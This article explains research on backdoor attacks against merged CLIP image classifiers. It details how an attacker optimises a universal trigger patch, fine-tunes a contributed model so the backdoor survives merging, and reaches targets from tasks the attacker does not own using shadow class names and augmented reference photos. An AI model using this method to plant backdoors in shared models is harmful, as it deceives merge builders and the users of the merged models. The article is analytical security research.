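In this stage the attacker adjusts only the colours inside the patch, keeping the model's weights and the patch's size and position fixed. Because the sum runs over the whole dataset, one pattern has to work for every image, which is why Zhang and colleagues call it a universal trigger. For on-task attacks they used a patch of 22 by 22 pixels, which covers 1% of the image.

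Because the attacker doesn't know $\Delta\theta_{\text{benign}}$, they optimise the patch on the pre-trained model, $M_{\theta_{\text{pre}}}$. Zhang and colleagues repeated the on-task attack with an attacker who knew the honest task vectors. Under task arithmetic, the attack success rate rose from 98.14% to 100%, so the on-task attack works almost as well without that knowledge.

### Stage 2: fine-tuning the contributed model

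In the second stage the trigger stays fixed and the attacker fine-tunes the model they will contribute. The objective has two parts:

$$\min_{\theta_{\text{adv}}} \frac{1}{|D_{\text{adv}}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{adv}}} \Big[\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(M_{\theta_{\text{adv}}}(x, C_{\text{adv}}),\, y\big) + \alpha \cdot \mathcal{L}_{BD}(x, c, t)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on images $x$ with their correct labels $y$, which gives the model the accuracy that the attacker advertises. The second term, the backdoor loss, trains the response to the trigger. $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$. They found that the attack success rate was high once $\alpha$ reached about 5, and that larger values did not reduce the merged model's accuracy.

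The obvious backdoor loss is cross-entropy on the attacker's own model, $\mathcal{L}_{CE}(M_{\theta_{\text{adv}}}(x \oplus t, C_{\text{adv}}), c)$. It covers only the case $\lambda = 1$. Zhang and colleagues replace it with the feature-interpolation loss, which scores a mixture of two image features:

$$F = p \cdot V_{\text{adv}}(x \oplus t) + (1-p) \cdot V_{\text{pre}}(x \oplus t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{BD}(x, c, t) = \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big([\langle F, T(c_1)\rangle, \dots, \langle F, T(c_k)\rangle],\; c\big)$$

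$V_{\text{adv}}$ is the visual encoder of the attacker's model and $V_{\text{pre}}$ is that of the pre-trained model. The mixing weight $p$ is drawn at random between 0.1 and 1 at each training step. It stands in for the merging coefficient, so a step with $p = 0.3$ trains on a rough approximation of the feature that a merge with $\lambda = 0.3$ would produce, and the attacker never has to build a merged model. Because the trigger and the pre-trained weights are now fixed, $V_{\text{pre}}(x \oplus t)$ stays constant, and training can improve the mixture only by changing $V_{\text{adv}}(x \oplus t)$.

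The 2024 paper is inconsistent about the mixture. Its main text gives the equation above, but Algorithm 1 in the appendix multiplies the pre-trained feature by $p$ and the attacker's by $1-p$. If $p$ came from the whole range between 0 and 1, the swap would make no difference, since $p$ and $1-p$ would have the same distribution. With a range of 0.1 to 1, the algorithm's version gives the attacker's feature a weight between 0 and 0.9. The attacker's model would then never be trained at full strength, and some steps would be wasted on mixtures made up almost entirely of the pre-trained feature, which training cannot change. The swap is probably a notation error, because the equation fits the stated purpose better and the algorithm gives no range for $p$. The paper doesn't make clear which version produced the results.

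### Why the attack needs both stages

The effect of each stage is easiest to see in the margin, meaning the target class's lead over its best rival. Leads mix in the same proportions as features, so a mixture with weight $p$ has the margin

$$m(p) = (1-p)\,m(0) + p\,m(1)$$

if the same rival is strongest at both ends. If the strongest rival changes along the way, the true margin is at least this large, so the formula errs on the side of caution.

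Suppose an attacker skips the first stage and uses a plain patch. With invented numbers, let the margin be $-0.2$ at coefficient 0, where the model still recognises the picture correctly, and $+0.8$ at coefficient 1. Then

$$m(p) = -0.2\,(1-p) + 0.8\,p = p - 0.2.$$

The attack works at a coefficient of 0.3, where the margin is $+0.1$, but fails at 0.15, where the margin is $-0.05$, even though the attacker's own model responds to the patch perfectly.

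Could the attacker make up for this with harder training in the second stage? To win at $p = 0.1$ they need

$$0.9 \times (-0.2) + 0.1 \times m(1) > 0,$$

so $m(1)$ must be larger than 1.8. *Backdoor Vectors* writes the CLIP score as a cosine similarity, which amounts to giving every image feature and text vector a length of 1. For a feature of length 1, the lead of $c$ over a rival $r$ can't exceed the length of $T(c) - T(r)$. If the two text vectors are orthogonal, that length is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If they are more alike, with a cosine of 0.5 for instance, it is only 1. A margin of 1.8 is therefore out of reach, however long the attacker trains. (The ceiling assumes that the features have length 1 when they are mixed. If an implementation mixes the encoder's raw outputs and rescales them afterwards, the attacker could also gain influence by making their own feature longer.)

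The first stage optimises a patch to shrink the deficit at coefficient 0. If the patch reduces the deficit from 0.2 to 0.02, the margin needed at full strength falls from 1.8 to 0.18. If it turns the deficit into a small lead, any positive margin at full strength is enough. The table compares three invented attackers.

| Invented attacker | Margin at 0 | Margin at 1 | At 0.1 | At 0.15 | At 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
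| Backdoor training with a plain patch | −0.20 | +0.80 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Optimised patch, ordinary fine-tuning | +0.05 | −0.30 | +0.02 | −0.00 | −0.06 |
| Optimised patch and backdoor training | +0.05 | +0.80 | +0.13 | +0.16 | +0.28 |

The attacker with an optimised patch and ordinary fine-tuning fails at 0.3 because their fine-tuning on CIFAR100 makes the model better at recognising CIFAR100 pictures, including those with a patch in the corner.

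In the example, the feature-interpolation loss also pushes the attacker's feature deeper into the target region than plain cross-entropy does. With $\kappa = 100$ and a single rival, plain cross-entropy is already below 0.0001 once the margin at full strength reaches 0.1, so training barely increases it further. But if the deficit at coefficient 0 is 0.2, a margin of 0.1 at full strength wins only for coefficients above two thirds. At a step with $p = 0.3$, the margin is $-0.11$ and the feature-interpolation loss is about 11, so training keeps increasing the margin. The optimised trigger reduces the deficit at coefficient 0, which makes the extra margin at full strength enough for more images.

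### What the 2024 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately, in merges of six models with CIFAR100 as the adversary task and "aquarium fish" as the target class. The table gives the attack success rates as percentages.

| Variant of the attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal trigger only | 0.45 | 18.2 | 52.27 | 42.17 | 23.22 | 11.47 |
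| Feature-interpolation loss only | 100 | 21.76 | 5.24 | 2.9 | 7.85 | 2.39 |
| Both | 100 | 98.14 | 99.26 | 96.71 | 99.48 | 99.15 |

With ImageNet100 as the adversary task, the full attack reached 99.98% under task arithmetic, compared with 34% for the trigger alone and 5.96% for the loss alone. The full attack's result is far more than the sum of the other two, as expected from the margin argument.

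The trigger alone succeeds on 18.2% of images, whereas the same kind of trigger sent 96.44% to the target class in the honest merge. The honest merge contains no CIFAR100 model, but the test of the trigger alone adds the attacker's CIFAR100 model without backdoor training. On that model by itself, the trigger succeeds on 0.45% of images. So adding one normally trained CIFAR100 model with a coefficient of 0.3 is apparently enough to stop the trigger from working on most images. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' explanation that both partial variants fail because each meets the condition at only one end. The backdoor training must therefore keep the trigger working at $\lambda = 1$ and also stop the attacker's ordinary fine-tuning from cancelling the first stage.

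The trigger alone works best under TIES and RegMean. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the merged weights staying closer to the pre-trained model, on which the attacker optimised the patch. The loss alone works best under task arithmetic, but never exceeds about 22%, roughly what Dynamic Backdoor achieved.

They also compared the two backdoor losses while keeping the optimised trigger. The feature-interpolation loss gave a higher attack success rate than cross-entropy on every model they tried, with almost no effect on accuracy. The gain was largest on ViT-L/14, a visual encoder with about three times as many parameters as ViT-B/32, the encoder in most of their experiments. (B and L stand for base and large, and the number is the width in pixels of the squares the encoder cuts an image into.) On ViT-L/14 the feature-interpolation loss still reached around 90%, and cross-entropy did much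 worse. The first stage may work less well on larger models, which would leave more images with a deficit at coefficient 0 for the second stage to make up, but nobody has measured the margins.

Several other checks concern how much the on-task result depends on the default setting:

- The attack succeeded on 100% of images with two models in the merge, 99.89% with four, 98.14% with six and 92.52% with eight, all under task arithmetic. The attacker's coefficient was 0.3 each time, so the decline must come from the growing honest part of the merge.
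- With "bear" or "orchid" as the target class the figures were 99.91% and 99.95%. With street-view house numbers or aerial photographs as the adversary task they were 99.4% and 99.89%.
- On ViT-L/14 the full attack reached 94.53% under task arithmetic and more than 98% under the four other methods.
- With a faint perturbation in place of a visible patch it reached 94.52% under task arithmetic. The best of three older attacks with invisible triggers reached 13.48%.

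The backdoor barely changed the merged model's accuracy. Under task arithmetic, accuracy averaged over the six tasks was 76.51% for the clean merge and 76.39% for the backdoored one. The two averages differed by less than 0.2 percentage points across all five merging methods and both adversary tasks, and the backdoored merge was sometimes more accurate. On CIFAR100 alone, accuracy under task arithmetic fell from 75% to 74.55%, a drop small enough to attribute to chance.

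### Where the on-task attack is weaker

All these results come from merges of models for different tasks. If every contributor fine-tunes on the same task, the pre-trained model is a poor substitute for the honest merge, because the honest models have all learned to recognise the images that the attacker wants to redirect. For this case, Zhang and colleagues have the attacker first fine-tune a clean model on their own task and optimise the trigger against that model instead. The same model also supplies the second feature in the interpolation loss. In experiments with plain averaging, the attack success rate fell as the number of models grew but stayed above 90%.

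*Backdoor Vectors* re-tested both situations in 2025 using task arithmetic, and averaged the results over five target classes per adversary task. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Merge | Coefficient | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, different tasks, ViT-B/32 | 0.2 | 99.92 | 99.89 |
| Six models, same task, ViT-B/32 | 0.2 | 34.94 | 96.95 |
| Ten models, same task, ViT-B/32 | 0.1 | 27.29 | 84.01 |
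| Ten models, same task, ViT-L/14 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The re-test confirms the 2024 result at a smaller coefficient for merges of different tasks, but the attack did much worse in merges of the same task, reaching 27.29% compared with the more than 90% that Zhang and colleagues reported. The choice of target classes may explain part of this gap. The five CIFAR100 targets in the 2025 paper are beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale, which are easy to confuse with one another, while the default target in 2024 was the aquarium fish. The attack did far better on ImageNet100, where the targets are more varied and include a macaw, a harvestman and an electric ray. The 27.29% figure also has a standard deviation of about 12 points.

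The merging coefficient also matters. Merging ten models with equal weights gives each a coefficient of 0.1, the lowest value in the feature-interpolation loss's training range. At 0.1, the margin at coefficient 0 has nine times the weight of the margin at coefficient 1, so the attack depends almost entirely on the first stage, which has to work against nine models trained to resist it.

There are two untested explanations for the near-total failure on ViT-L/14. Zhang and colleagues, who saw a milder failure on this encoder, suspect that larger models are more robust. *Backdoor Vectors* suggests that the cause is the encoder's patch size, since a 22-by-22-pixel trigger fits inside one of ViT-B/32's 32-pixel patches but is larger than ViT-L/14's 14-pixel patches.

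## What does the attacker lack in the off-task case, and how is it replaced?

An off-task attacker goes through the same two stages as an on-task one. They first find a patch that works at a merging coefficient of 0, then fine-tune a model that responds to it at full strength. But they have much less to work with. In the first stage the attacker would ideally solve

$$\min_t \sum_{x \in D_{\text{tgt}}} \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big[M_{\theta_{\text{pre}} + \Delta\theta_{\text{benign}}}(x \oplus t,\, C_{\text{tgt}}),\; c\big],$$

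where $D_{\text{tgt}}$ stands for the images of the target task and $C_{\text{tgt}}$ for its class names. An attacker who contributes CIFAR100 and attacks CIFAR100 can use their own images and their own list. If the same attacker aims at "Acura RL" in Cars196, they have neither the car photographs nor the names of the other 195 cars. They also have no control over the task vector for Cars196, which is now part of $\Delta\theta_{\text{benign}}$ and which an honest contributor trained on the very images the attacker wants to redirect.

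Zhang and colleagues replace the missing class names with random ones and the missing images with altered copies of five photographs. They have no substitute for control over the honest car model, so the second stage has to overcome that model's effect.

### The honest model for the target task

When the merge contains only the honest contributions, a trigger optimised on the pre-trained model succeeds much less often off-task than on-task. Zhang and colleagues found this gap under all four merging methods they tried. The table lists attack success rates in per cent.

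| Merging method | On-task trigger | Off-task trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 96.44 | 61.08 |
| TIES | 98.25 | 64.12 |
| RegMean | 95.88 | 63.04 |
| AdaMerging | 97.16 | 48.76 |

The on-task trigger works on nearly every image, but the off-task trigger fails on almost four in ten under the first three methods and on half under AdaMerging. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the target task's own task vector, which is in the merge only in the off-task case.

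Weight disentanglement, which relates changes in the weights to changes in the function, makes this explanation more precise. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, define it by the condition

$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_i \tau_i) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to task } i, \\ f(x;\, \theta_{\text{pre}}) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks,} \end{cases}$$

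for any choice of coefficients $\alpha_t$. In other words, only the car task vector affects how the merged model processes car photographs, and the model processes images from outside all the merged tasks exactly as the pre-trained model does.

The honest merge in this experiment combines models for cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets, but no CIFAR100 model. If the condition held exactly, the merge would process a CIFAR100 picture just as the pre-trained model does, and a patch optimised on the pre-trained model would work equally well on the merge. A car photograph falls under the first case, where the merge behaves like the pre-trained model plus the scaled car vector, and the attacker never had access to that model.

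The property comes from pre-training. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* reports that adding task vectors performs barely better than chance when the models were fine-tuned from random weights. Pre-training makes merging possible, so it probably also helps the on-task trigger survive.

Including the attacker's model in the merge raises the attack success rate under task arithmetic from 61.08% to 96.28%, while accuracy on ordinary car photographs hardly changes (64.94% without the attacker's model and 64.89% with it). So the attacker's CIFAR100 vector has a large effect on car photographs with the patch and little effect on those without it. Under exact disentanglement, the vector would have no effect on either, which would also make the second stage useless off-task.

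Liu and colleagues give a condition that helps to describe this. If the model's output changes linearly with its weights, two tasks $t$ and $j$ are disentangled when

$$\tau_j^\top J(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ of task } t,$$

where $J(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Applied to the attack, the attacker needs $\tau_{\text{adv}}^\top J(x)$ to be near zero for an ordinary car photograph, and $\tau_{\text{adv}}^\top J(x \oplus t)$ to be large and in favour of "Acura RL" once the patch is present. According to Liu and colleagues, the condition fails when two tasks rely on the same internal features of the network, and in practice they often do. An off-task attacker benefits from that overlap, provided that it shows up only in the presence of the patch.

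The 35-point gap between the on-task and off-task triggers may not come entirely from the car model, because the triggers also differ in size, in the class names and images used to optimise them, and in the target class. Testing the off-task trigger on the pre-trained model, and on an honest merge without the car model, would separate these causes, but Zhang and colleagues report neither test. The AdaMerging figures give their explanation some support. Of these four methods, AdaMerging has the highest accuracy on cars (70.65%, against 64.94% to 67.19% for the others), and the off-task trigger does worst under it.

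Knowing the honest task vectors helps the attacker only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole attack with an attacker who had them, the off-task success rate under task arithmetic rose from 96.28% to 97.93%. The attacker may be able to get them easily on an open platform, where anybody can download the other models, but even keeping the other contributions secret would protect a merge very little.

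The honest car model therefore matters a great deal in the first stage but much less in the final result, because the second stage recovers most of the lost attack success. Assuming the attacker's model didn't spoil the attack on any image where the trigger already worked, it made the attack succeed on about nine in ten of the images where the trigger had failed.

The choice of backdoor loss therefore matters more in the off-task case. Ordinary cross-entropy on the attacker's own model gave an off-task rate of 84.2%, and the feature-interpolation loss gave 96.3%. On ViT-L/14, the largest encoder tested, the off-task rate rose from 34.7% to 88.3%, a much larger gain than the on-task rise from 74.8% to 94.5%. This is expected from the margin argument, because off-task attackers have larger deficits to make up.

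### Random class names for the missing labels

The attacker knows the name "Acura RL" but not "BMW X3" or any other name on the list. Zhang and colleagues have the attacker draw $s$ class names at random and put the target class in front of them:

$$C_{\text{shadow}} = [c,\, c'_1, \dots, c'_s]$$

In the off-task case, the attacker lacks the target task's real list of classes. Zhang and colleagues replace it in both stages with "shadow classes", $C_{\text{shadow}}$, which by default are 300 random names from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The names can be unrelated to the target task, such as "apple" or "office" when the task is about cars. They reason that if a trigger brings images closer to the target class than to many random classes, it will do the same whatever the other classes are.

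The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows how this works. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model assigns to shadow class $c'_i$ for an image with feature $F$. The direction in which a small change of $F$ reduces the loss fastest is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{s} q_i \,\big[T(c) - T(c'_i)\big].$$

Each term moves the feature towards the target class and away from one of the shadow classes, and the shadow classes the model currently scores highest have the most influence. With ten random names, a feature can be closer to $T(c)$ than to any of them without being very close to $T(c)$, for instance by moving away from "apple" and a few other words unrelated to cars. With 300 names spread over many subjects, there are far fewer such shortcuts. The remaining solutions mainly have closeness to the target class in common, and that carries over to a class list the attacker has never seen.

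Directly maximising the similarity score $\langle F, T(c)\rangle$ would be simpler and would need no list of class names, but a high score for the target class does not guarantee that the model predicts it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patch raises the score of the target, "Acura RL", from 0.20 to 0.30 and that of "BMW X3" from 0.25 to 0.35. The objective has improved by 0.10, but the model still answers "BMW X3". Cross-entropy over a list of names does not improve when all the scores rise equally.

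Direct maximisation also has no natural stopping point. With the usual constant $\kappa = 100$ and a lead of 0.1 over each of the 300 shadow classes, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.014, so the backdoor term has little further influence on the weights and ordinary fine-tuning dominates. The similarity score rewards the next increase as much as the first. The backdoor term then goes on distorting the encoder throughout training, which is probably why this version damages the merged model. Zhang and colleagues say that it introduces abnormal similarity scores between image features and text vectors. They measured the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the clean merge:

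| Version of the attack | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct maximisation, no shadow classes | 4.68 | 3.73 | 1.89 | 3.43 |
| Cross-entropy with shadow classes | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

A negative number means that the backdoored merge was slightly more accurate. Someone who builds the merge with and without each contribution and compares the results on held-out data would easily notice a loss of 4.68 points. Ilharco and colleagues selected models in a similar way, and they would probably have left out a contributor who lowered the average that much. The attacker therefore needs shadow classes to meet the utility goal, regardless of their effect on the success rate.

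### Five photographs for the missing images

An on-task attacker optimises the patch on thousands of their own images. An off-task attacker could do the same with CIFAR100 images, but a patch that works on small pictures of apples and whales may not work on photographs of cars. The attacker therefore uses the five images of the target class, which Zhang and colleagues call reference images.

The reference images leave the attacker almost nothing to optimise, because the model already recognises them as an Acura RL and the loss is close to zero before the attacker adds a patch. To optimise the universal trigger, the attacker needs images that the model does not already classify as an Acura RL.

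Adversarial data augmentation turns the reference images into such a set. The attacker crops a random region of a reference image and adds a perturbation, too faint for a person to notice, that makes the pre-trained model assign the crop to one of the shadow classes. The result still looks like part of an Acura, but the model might classify it as an apple. Repeating this with different crops and shadow classes gives a large collection of images from the right domain that the model does not assign to the target class. The attacker optimises the patch on this collection.

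The collection is still an imperfect stand-in for Cars196. A photograph of a BMW gets a low score for "Acura RL" because it shows a different car, while an altered Acura gets a low score because of a tiny perturbation designed for one particular model. There is no guarantee that a patch that overcomes the second will overcome the first, so the argument for augmentation rests on experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested its parts with ViT-B/16, an encoder that cuts images into smaller squares than the default ViT-B/32. CIFAR100 was the adversary task, and the target class came from Cars196. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

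| Change to the reference images | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| Perturbation only | 60.98 | 55.62 | 56.19 |
| Random colour changes and perturbation | 58.48 | 39.58 | 45.31 |
| Random crops and perturbation | 94.78 | 91.85 | 92.86 |

Unaltered reference images are nearly useless, which confirms that images already in the target class contribute very little to training the patch. Adding the perturbation brings the rate to about 60%, and adding crops raises it by more than 30 points. Colour changes give a worse result than no variation at all, so variety alone doesn't explain why cropping helps. Cropping may help because a wheel, a door or a stretch of road could come from almost any car photograph, whereas a recoloured picture still shows the same complete Acura, but nobody has tested this. The experiment also leaves out crops without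 a perturbation, which may already be hard enough to recognise if they are tight, so the perturbation's share of the final 94.78% is unknown.

### "Acura RL" from start to finish

Suppose the attacker contributes a CIFAR100 model and has chosen "Acura RL" as the target class. Before the first stage, they collect five photographs of the car and draw 300 random class names. They crop and perturb the photographs until the pre-trained model misclassifies them as other classes on the list.

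In the first stage the attacker optimises the patch so that the pre-trained model picks "Acura RL" from the 301 names for every altered photograph:

$$\min_t \sum_{x \in D_{\text{ada}}} \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big[M_{\theta_{\text{pre}}}(x \oplus t,\, C_{\text{shadow}}),\; c\big],$$

where $D_{\text{ada}}$ is the collection of altered photographs. All three unknowns of the ideal objective have changed. $D_{\text{ada}}$ stands in for the car photographs, $C_{\text{shadow}}$ for the 196 names, and the pre-trained model for the honest merge.

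In the second stage, the attacker fine-tunes the CIFAR100 model with the patch fixed. The ordinary loss is the same as in the on-task attack, using CIFAR100 pictures, their correct labels and the 100 CIFAR100 names. The backdoor loss uses patched CIFAR100 pictures, but it compares the mixed features with the 301 shadow names, and the target is "Acura RL". The model thus learns to place a patched picture of a whale near the text vector of "Acura RL".

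| | On-task ("aquarium fish") | Off-task ("Acura RL") |
|---|---|---|
| Images for optimising the patch | CIFAR100 training pictures | Altered copies of five car photographs |
| Names for optimising the patch | CIFAR100's 100 classes | "Acura RL" and 300 random names |
| Images for fine-tuning | CIFAR100 | CIFAR100 |
| Names for the ordinary loss | CIFAR100's 100 classes | CIFAR100's 100 classes |
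| Names for the backdoor loss | CIFAR100's 100 classes | "Acura RL" and 300 random names |
| Patch | 1% of the image | 1.5% of the image |

The second stage uses no car photographs, so the attacker's model learns its response to the patch only from CIFAR100 pictures, and that response has to carry over to cars in the merged model. A small patch with a fixed pattern and position looks the same on a whale as on a BMW, so the encoder's response to it plausibly depends little on the rest of the picture. The final rate of 96.28% suggests that the response does carry over.

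Shadow classes alone do not make an ordinary backdoor work off-task. Zhang and colleagues gave BadNets and Dynamic Backdoor the same list of shadow class names, and both still failed because neither has a patch that works on car photographs at a coefficient of 0.

### What each substitute adds

Zhang and colleagues added the substitutes one at a time for two target classes, "Acura RL" and the airplane cabin class from SUN397, a scene recognition task. The baseline optimises the patch on CIFAR100 pictures and, like the second and third versions, maximises the similarity score directly. Only the last version uses shadow classes. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent from the 2024 experiments, with CIFAR100 as the adversary task.

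| Version of the attack | Target class | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Acura RL | 91.3 | 55.9 | 42.0 | 63.1 |
| With reference images | Acura RL | 99.2 | 88.0 | 77.3 | 88.2 |
| With augmentation as well | Acura RL | 99.1 | 93.7 | 81.5 | 91.4 |
| With shadow classes as well | Acura RL | 96.3 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 91.9 |
| Baseline | Airplane cabin | 98.8 | 78.4 | 67.8 | 81.7 |
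| With reference images | Airplane cabin | 98.9 | 64.5 | 14.8 | 59.4 |
| With augmentation as well | Airplane cabin | 99.9 | 96.8 | 92.8 | 96.5 |
| With shadow classes as well | Airplane cabin | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.7 |

Under task arithmetic, the baseline does better than its averages suggest, reaching 91.3% on cars and 98.8% on scenes without any reference images or shadow names. An attacker who knew that the merge would use task arithmetic, and who didn't mind the loss of accuracy, would gain little from these substitutes. They raise the success rate mainly under TIES and RegMean. Since the attacker doesn't know the merging method, they need the version with the substitutes, which works under every method.

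Reference images without augmentation help on cars but hurt on scenes, where the rate under RegMean falls from 67.8% to 14.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the defect described above, that the model already recognises the images. The ablation on ViT-B/16 used a different encoder and probably a different loss, which may explain why its rate of about 2% with unaltered reference images looks hard to reconcile with the car figures. In the table, the results without shadow classes come from direct maximisation, which still pushes the patch to increase the score on an image that the model already recognises. The ViT-B/16 ablation appears to use shadow classes throughout, since its best figures are identical to those of the full attack on that encoder. With cross-entropy over shadow classes, a recognised image contributes almost nothing to the patch's training. On this reading, augmentation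 matters most when the attacker also uses shadow classes, and the order in which Zhang and colleagues added the parts makes it look less important than it is.

Augmentation is the most important addition on scenes, raising the average attack success rate from 59.4% to 96.5%. On cars it adds only about three points. Shadow classes then add an average of half a point on cars, with success falling under task arithmetic and TIES but rising by almost eight points under RegMean. Their main benefit on cars is to cut the average accuracy loss from 3.43 points to 0.04, which makes the attack much harder to notice.

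Zhang and colleagues tested the "Acura RL" attack with 1 to 15 reference images and 10 to 300 shadow classes. The success rate rose steadily with both numbers until it levelled off. They conclude that a few photographs are enough, which makes the attack practical for any class whose pictures are easy to find.

### A larger patch

The default off-task patch is about 27 pixels wide, compared with 22 for the on-task patch, and has about 50% more pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the off-task attacker can adjust about 2,190 numbers and the on-task attacker about 1,450.

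Zhang and colleagues tested patches covering 0.5% to 2% of the image. The success rate stopped rising noticeably above about 1.5%. Off-task attacks needed a slightly larger patch to perform comparably to on-task ones, so they were given a larger default. The headline success rates of 98.14% on-task and 96.28% off-task therefore understate how much harder the off-task attack is, because the larger patch makes up part of the difference. In a merge of eight models, the off-task attack did slightly better than the on-task one, with 93.78% against 92.52%. This does not show that owning the target task is a disadvantage. A fair comparison would use the same patch size for both attacks and a range of target classes.

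### Target classes with similar names

Random names can't prepare the patch for the closest competitors. Suppose that the patch shifts an image feature by a distance $\eta$ in the direction of $T(c)$, and that text vectors have length 1. The lead of the target class over a rival $r$ then grows by

$$\eta\,\langle T(c),\, T(c) - T(r)\rangle = \eta\,(1 - \rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the two text vectors. For a rival with $\rho = 0.5$ the lead grows by $0.5\,\eta$, and for one with $\rho = 0.95$ it grows by only $0.05\,\eta$. A shift towards the target class has to be ten times as long to gain the same lead over the more similar rival. (These cosines are invented, and a patch could also move the feature along the small difference between the two vectors.) An on-task attacker sees the similar names during training and can optimise against them. An off-task attacker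 who draws "apple" and "office" has no information about what distinguishes one Acura from another.

This fits the small gain from shadow classes on Cars196 and the larger gain on SUN397, where many scenes have quite different names. It also fits the results for other target cars under task arithmetic. "Acura RL" reached 96.28%, "Porsche Panamera Sedan" 95.6% and "Acura Integra Type R" only 86.82%, while three randomly chosen on-task targets from CIFAR100 all exceeded 98%.

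Similar names cannot fully explain the variation, because "Acura RL" also competes with other Acuras and did almost ten points better than the Integra. Zhang and colleagues name the small number of reference images as a second cause. Five photographs may represent a car well or badly, and the *BadEncoder* experiments had already shown that the choice of a single reference picture can determine whether an attack works. Repeating the attack on the same class with different sets of five photographs would show how much of the variation is due to luck, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such repetitions for the three rates.

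The attacker in these experiments also had the benchmark's own label for the target class. For Cars196, Zhang and colleagues list the target as "Acura RL Sedan 2012", which includes the body type and model year. Several Cars196 classes differ only by body type or year, so an attacker who guessed the wording slightly wrong could end up with a trigger closer to a neighbouring class than to the intended one.

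## How often do off-task attacks succeed?

In Zhang and colleagues' main 2024 experiments, the off-task attack made merged models classify between 89% and almost 100% of images with the trigger as the target class. Each merge combined six models, all starting from CLIP with the ViT-B/32 encoder. Five came from honest contributors, who trained them on Cars196, SUN397 (scenes), EuroSAT (satellite images), GTSRB (traffic signs) and Pets (breeds of cats and dogs). The sixth was the attacker's, trained on either CIFAR100 or ImageNet100 (photographs in 100 categories). Zhang and colleagues tested each of the five merging methods and measured the attack success rate on the target task.

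### Merging methods and target classes

They picked one target class from each honest task. These are the attack success rates in per cent with CIFAR100 as the adversary task:

| Target class | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acura RL (Cars196) | 96.28 | 90.26 | 89.21 | 95.03 | 90.75 |
| Airplane cabin (SUN397) | 99.98 | 99.5 | 99.48 | 99.98 | 99.97 |
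| Forest (EuroSAT) | 99.96 | 99.58 | 98.92 | 99.83 | 99.54 |
| Stop sign (GTSRB) | 99.06 | 96.85 | 92.88 | 97.91 | 96.3 |
| Bengal cat (Pets) | 99.19 | 99.36 | 97.93 | 99.55 | 99.33 |

"Acura RL" is the hardest target under every method, and "stop sign" is the second hardest. This is expected, because they belong to the two tasks with many similar class names. The RegMean figure for cars is slightly below the 90% that Zhang and colleagues claim in their introduction.

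Zhang and colleagues give no off-task figures for a merge without an attacker, so the baseline must be estimated indirectly. For cars it is negligible, because BadNets and Dynamic Backdoor had success rates below 2.5% in the same merges. EuroSAT has only ten classes, and roughly a tenth of its images show forests, but a rate above 98% still means that the patch redirected almost all of the others.

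For cars, the attack success rate varies by seven percentage points with the merging method. The attack succeeds most often under task arithmetic, perhaps because that method passes on the attacker's whole task vector. When Zhang and colleagues left out the optimised trigger and kept only the backdoor training, the attack succeeded 6.58% of the time under task arithmetic but at most 1.16% under TIES, RegMean and Surgery.

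AdaMerging and Surgery produce the most accurate merges, but they offer little protection. Both adjust the merge on unlabelled images without a patch, so the trigger has no influence on the adjustment. Adding Surgery to AdaMerging lowers the success rate on cars by about four points, possibly because Surgery shifts the features of car photographs towards those of the honest car model. The effect on the other four classes is less than two points.

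### What changes the rate

The attack's success depends on the attacker's own task. Zhang and colleagues repeated the "Acura RL" attack with four attacker tasks, including SVHN (house numbers) and RESISC45 (aerial photographs). The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Adversary task | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 94.18 | 87.5 | 85.34 | 92.92 | 85.05 |
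| CIFAR100 | 96.28 | 90.26 | 89.21 | 95.03 | 90.75 |
| RESISC45 | 99.61 | 96.55 | 95.24 | 98.96 | 96.33 |
| ImageNet100 | 99.78 | 97.81 | 95.8 | 98.14 | 92.32 |

SVHN and CIFAR100 consist of images only 32 pixels wide, and the attack does worse with them under every method. The number of classes cannot explain this, since CIFAR100 and ImageNet100 both have 100. The attacker's model learns its response to the patch on pictures from the adversary task, and a response learned on sharp photographs may carry over better to photographs of cars, but four datasets are too few to confirm this. With ImageNet100, the attack also did well on the other target classes, exceeding 98% in 21 of the 25 combinations of method and class.

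The number of merged models has a small effect on the success rate. Under task arithmetic, the success rate on "Acura RL" was 97.22% with two models in the merge, 97.29% with four, 96.28% with six and 93.78% with eight. In the merge of two, the car model is the only one besides the attacker's, and the attack fails on about 3% of the images. The on-task attack's success rate fell more over the same range. The merging coefficient was 0.3 throughout, so these figures do not show what happens when the attacker's share shrinks as the merge grows.

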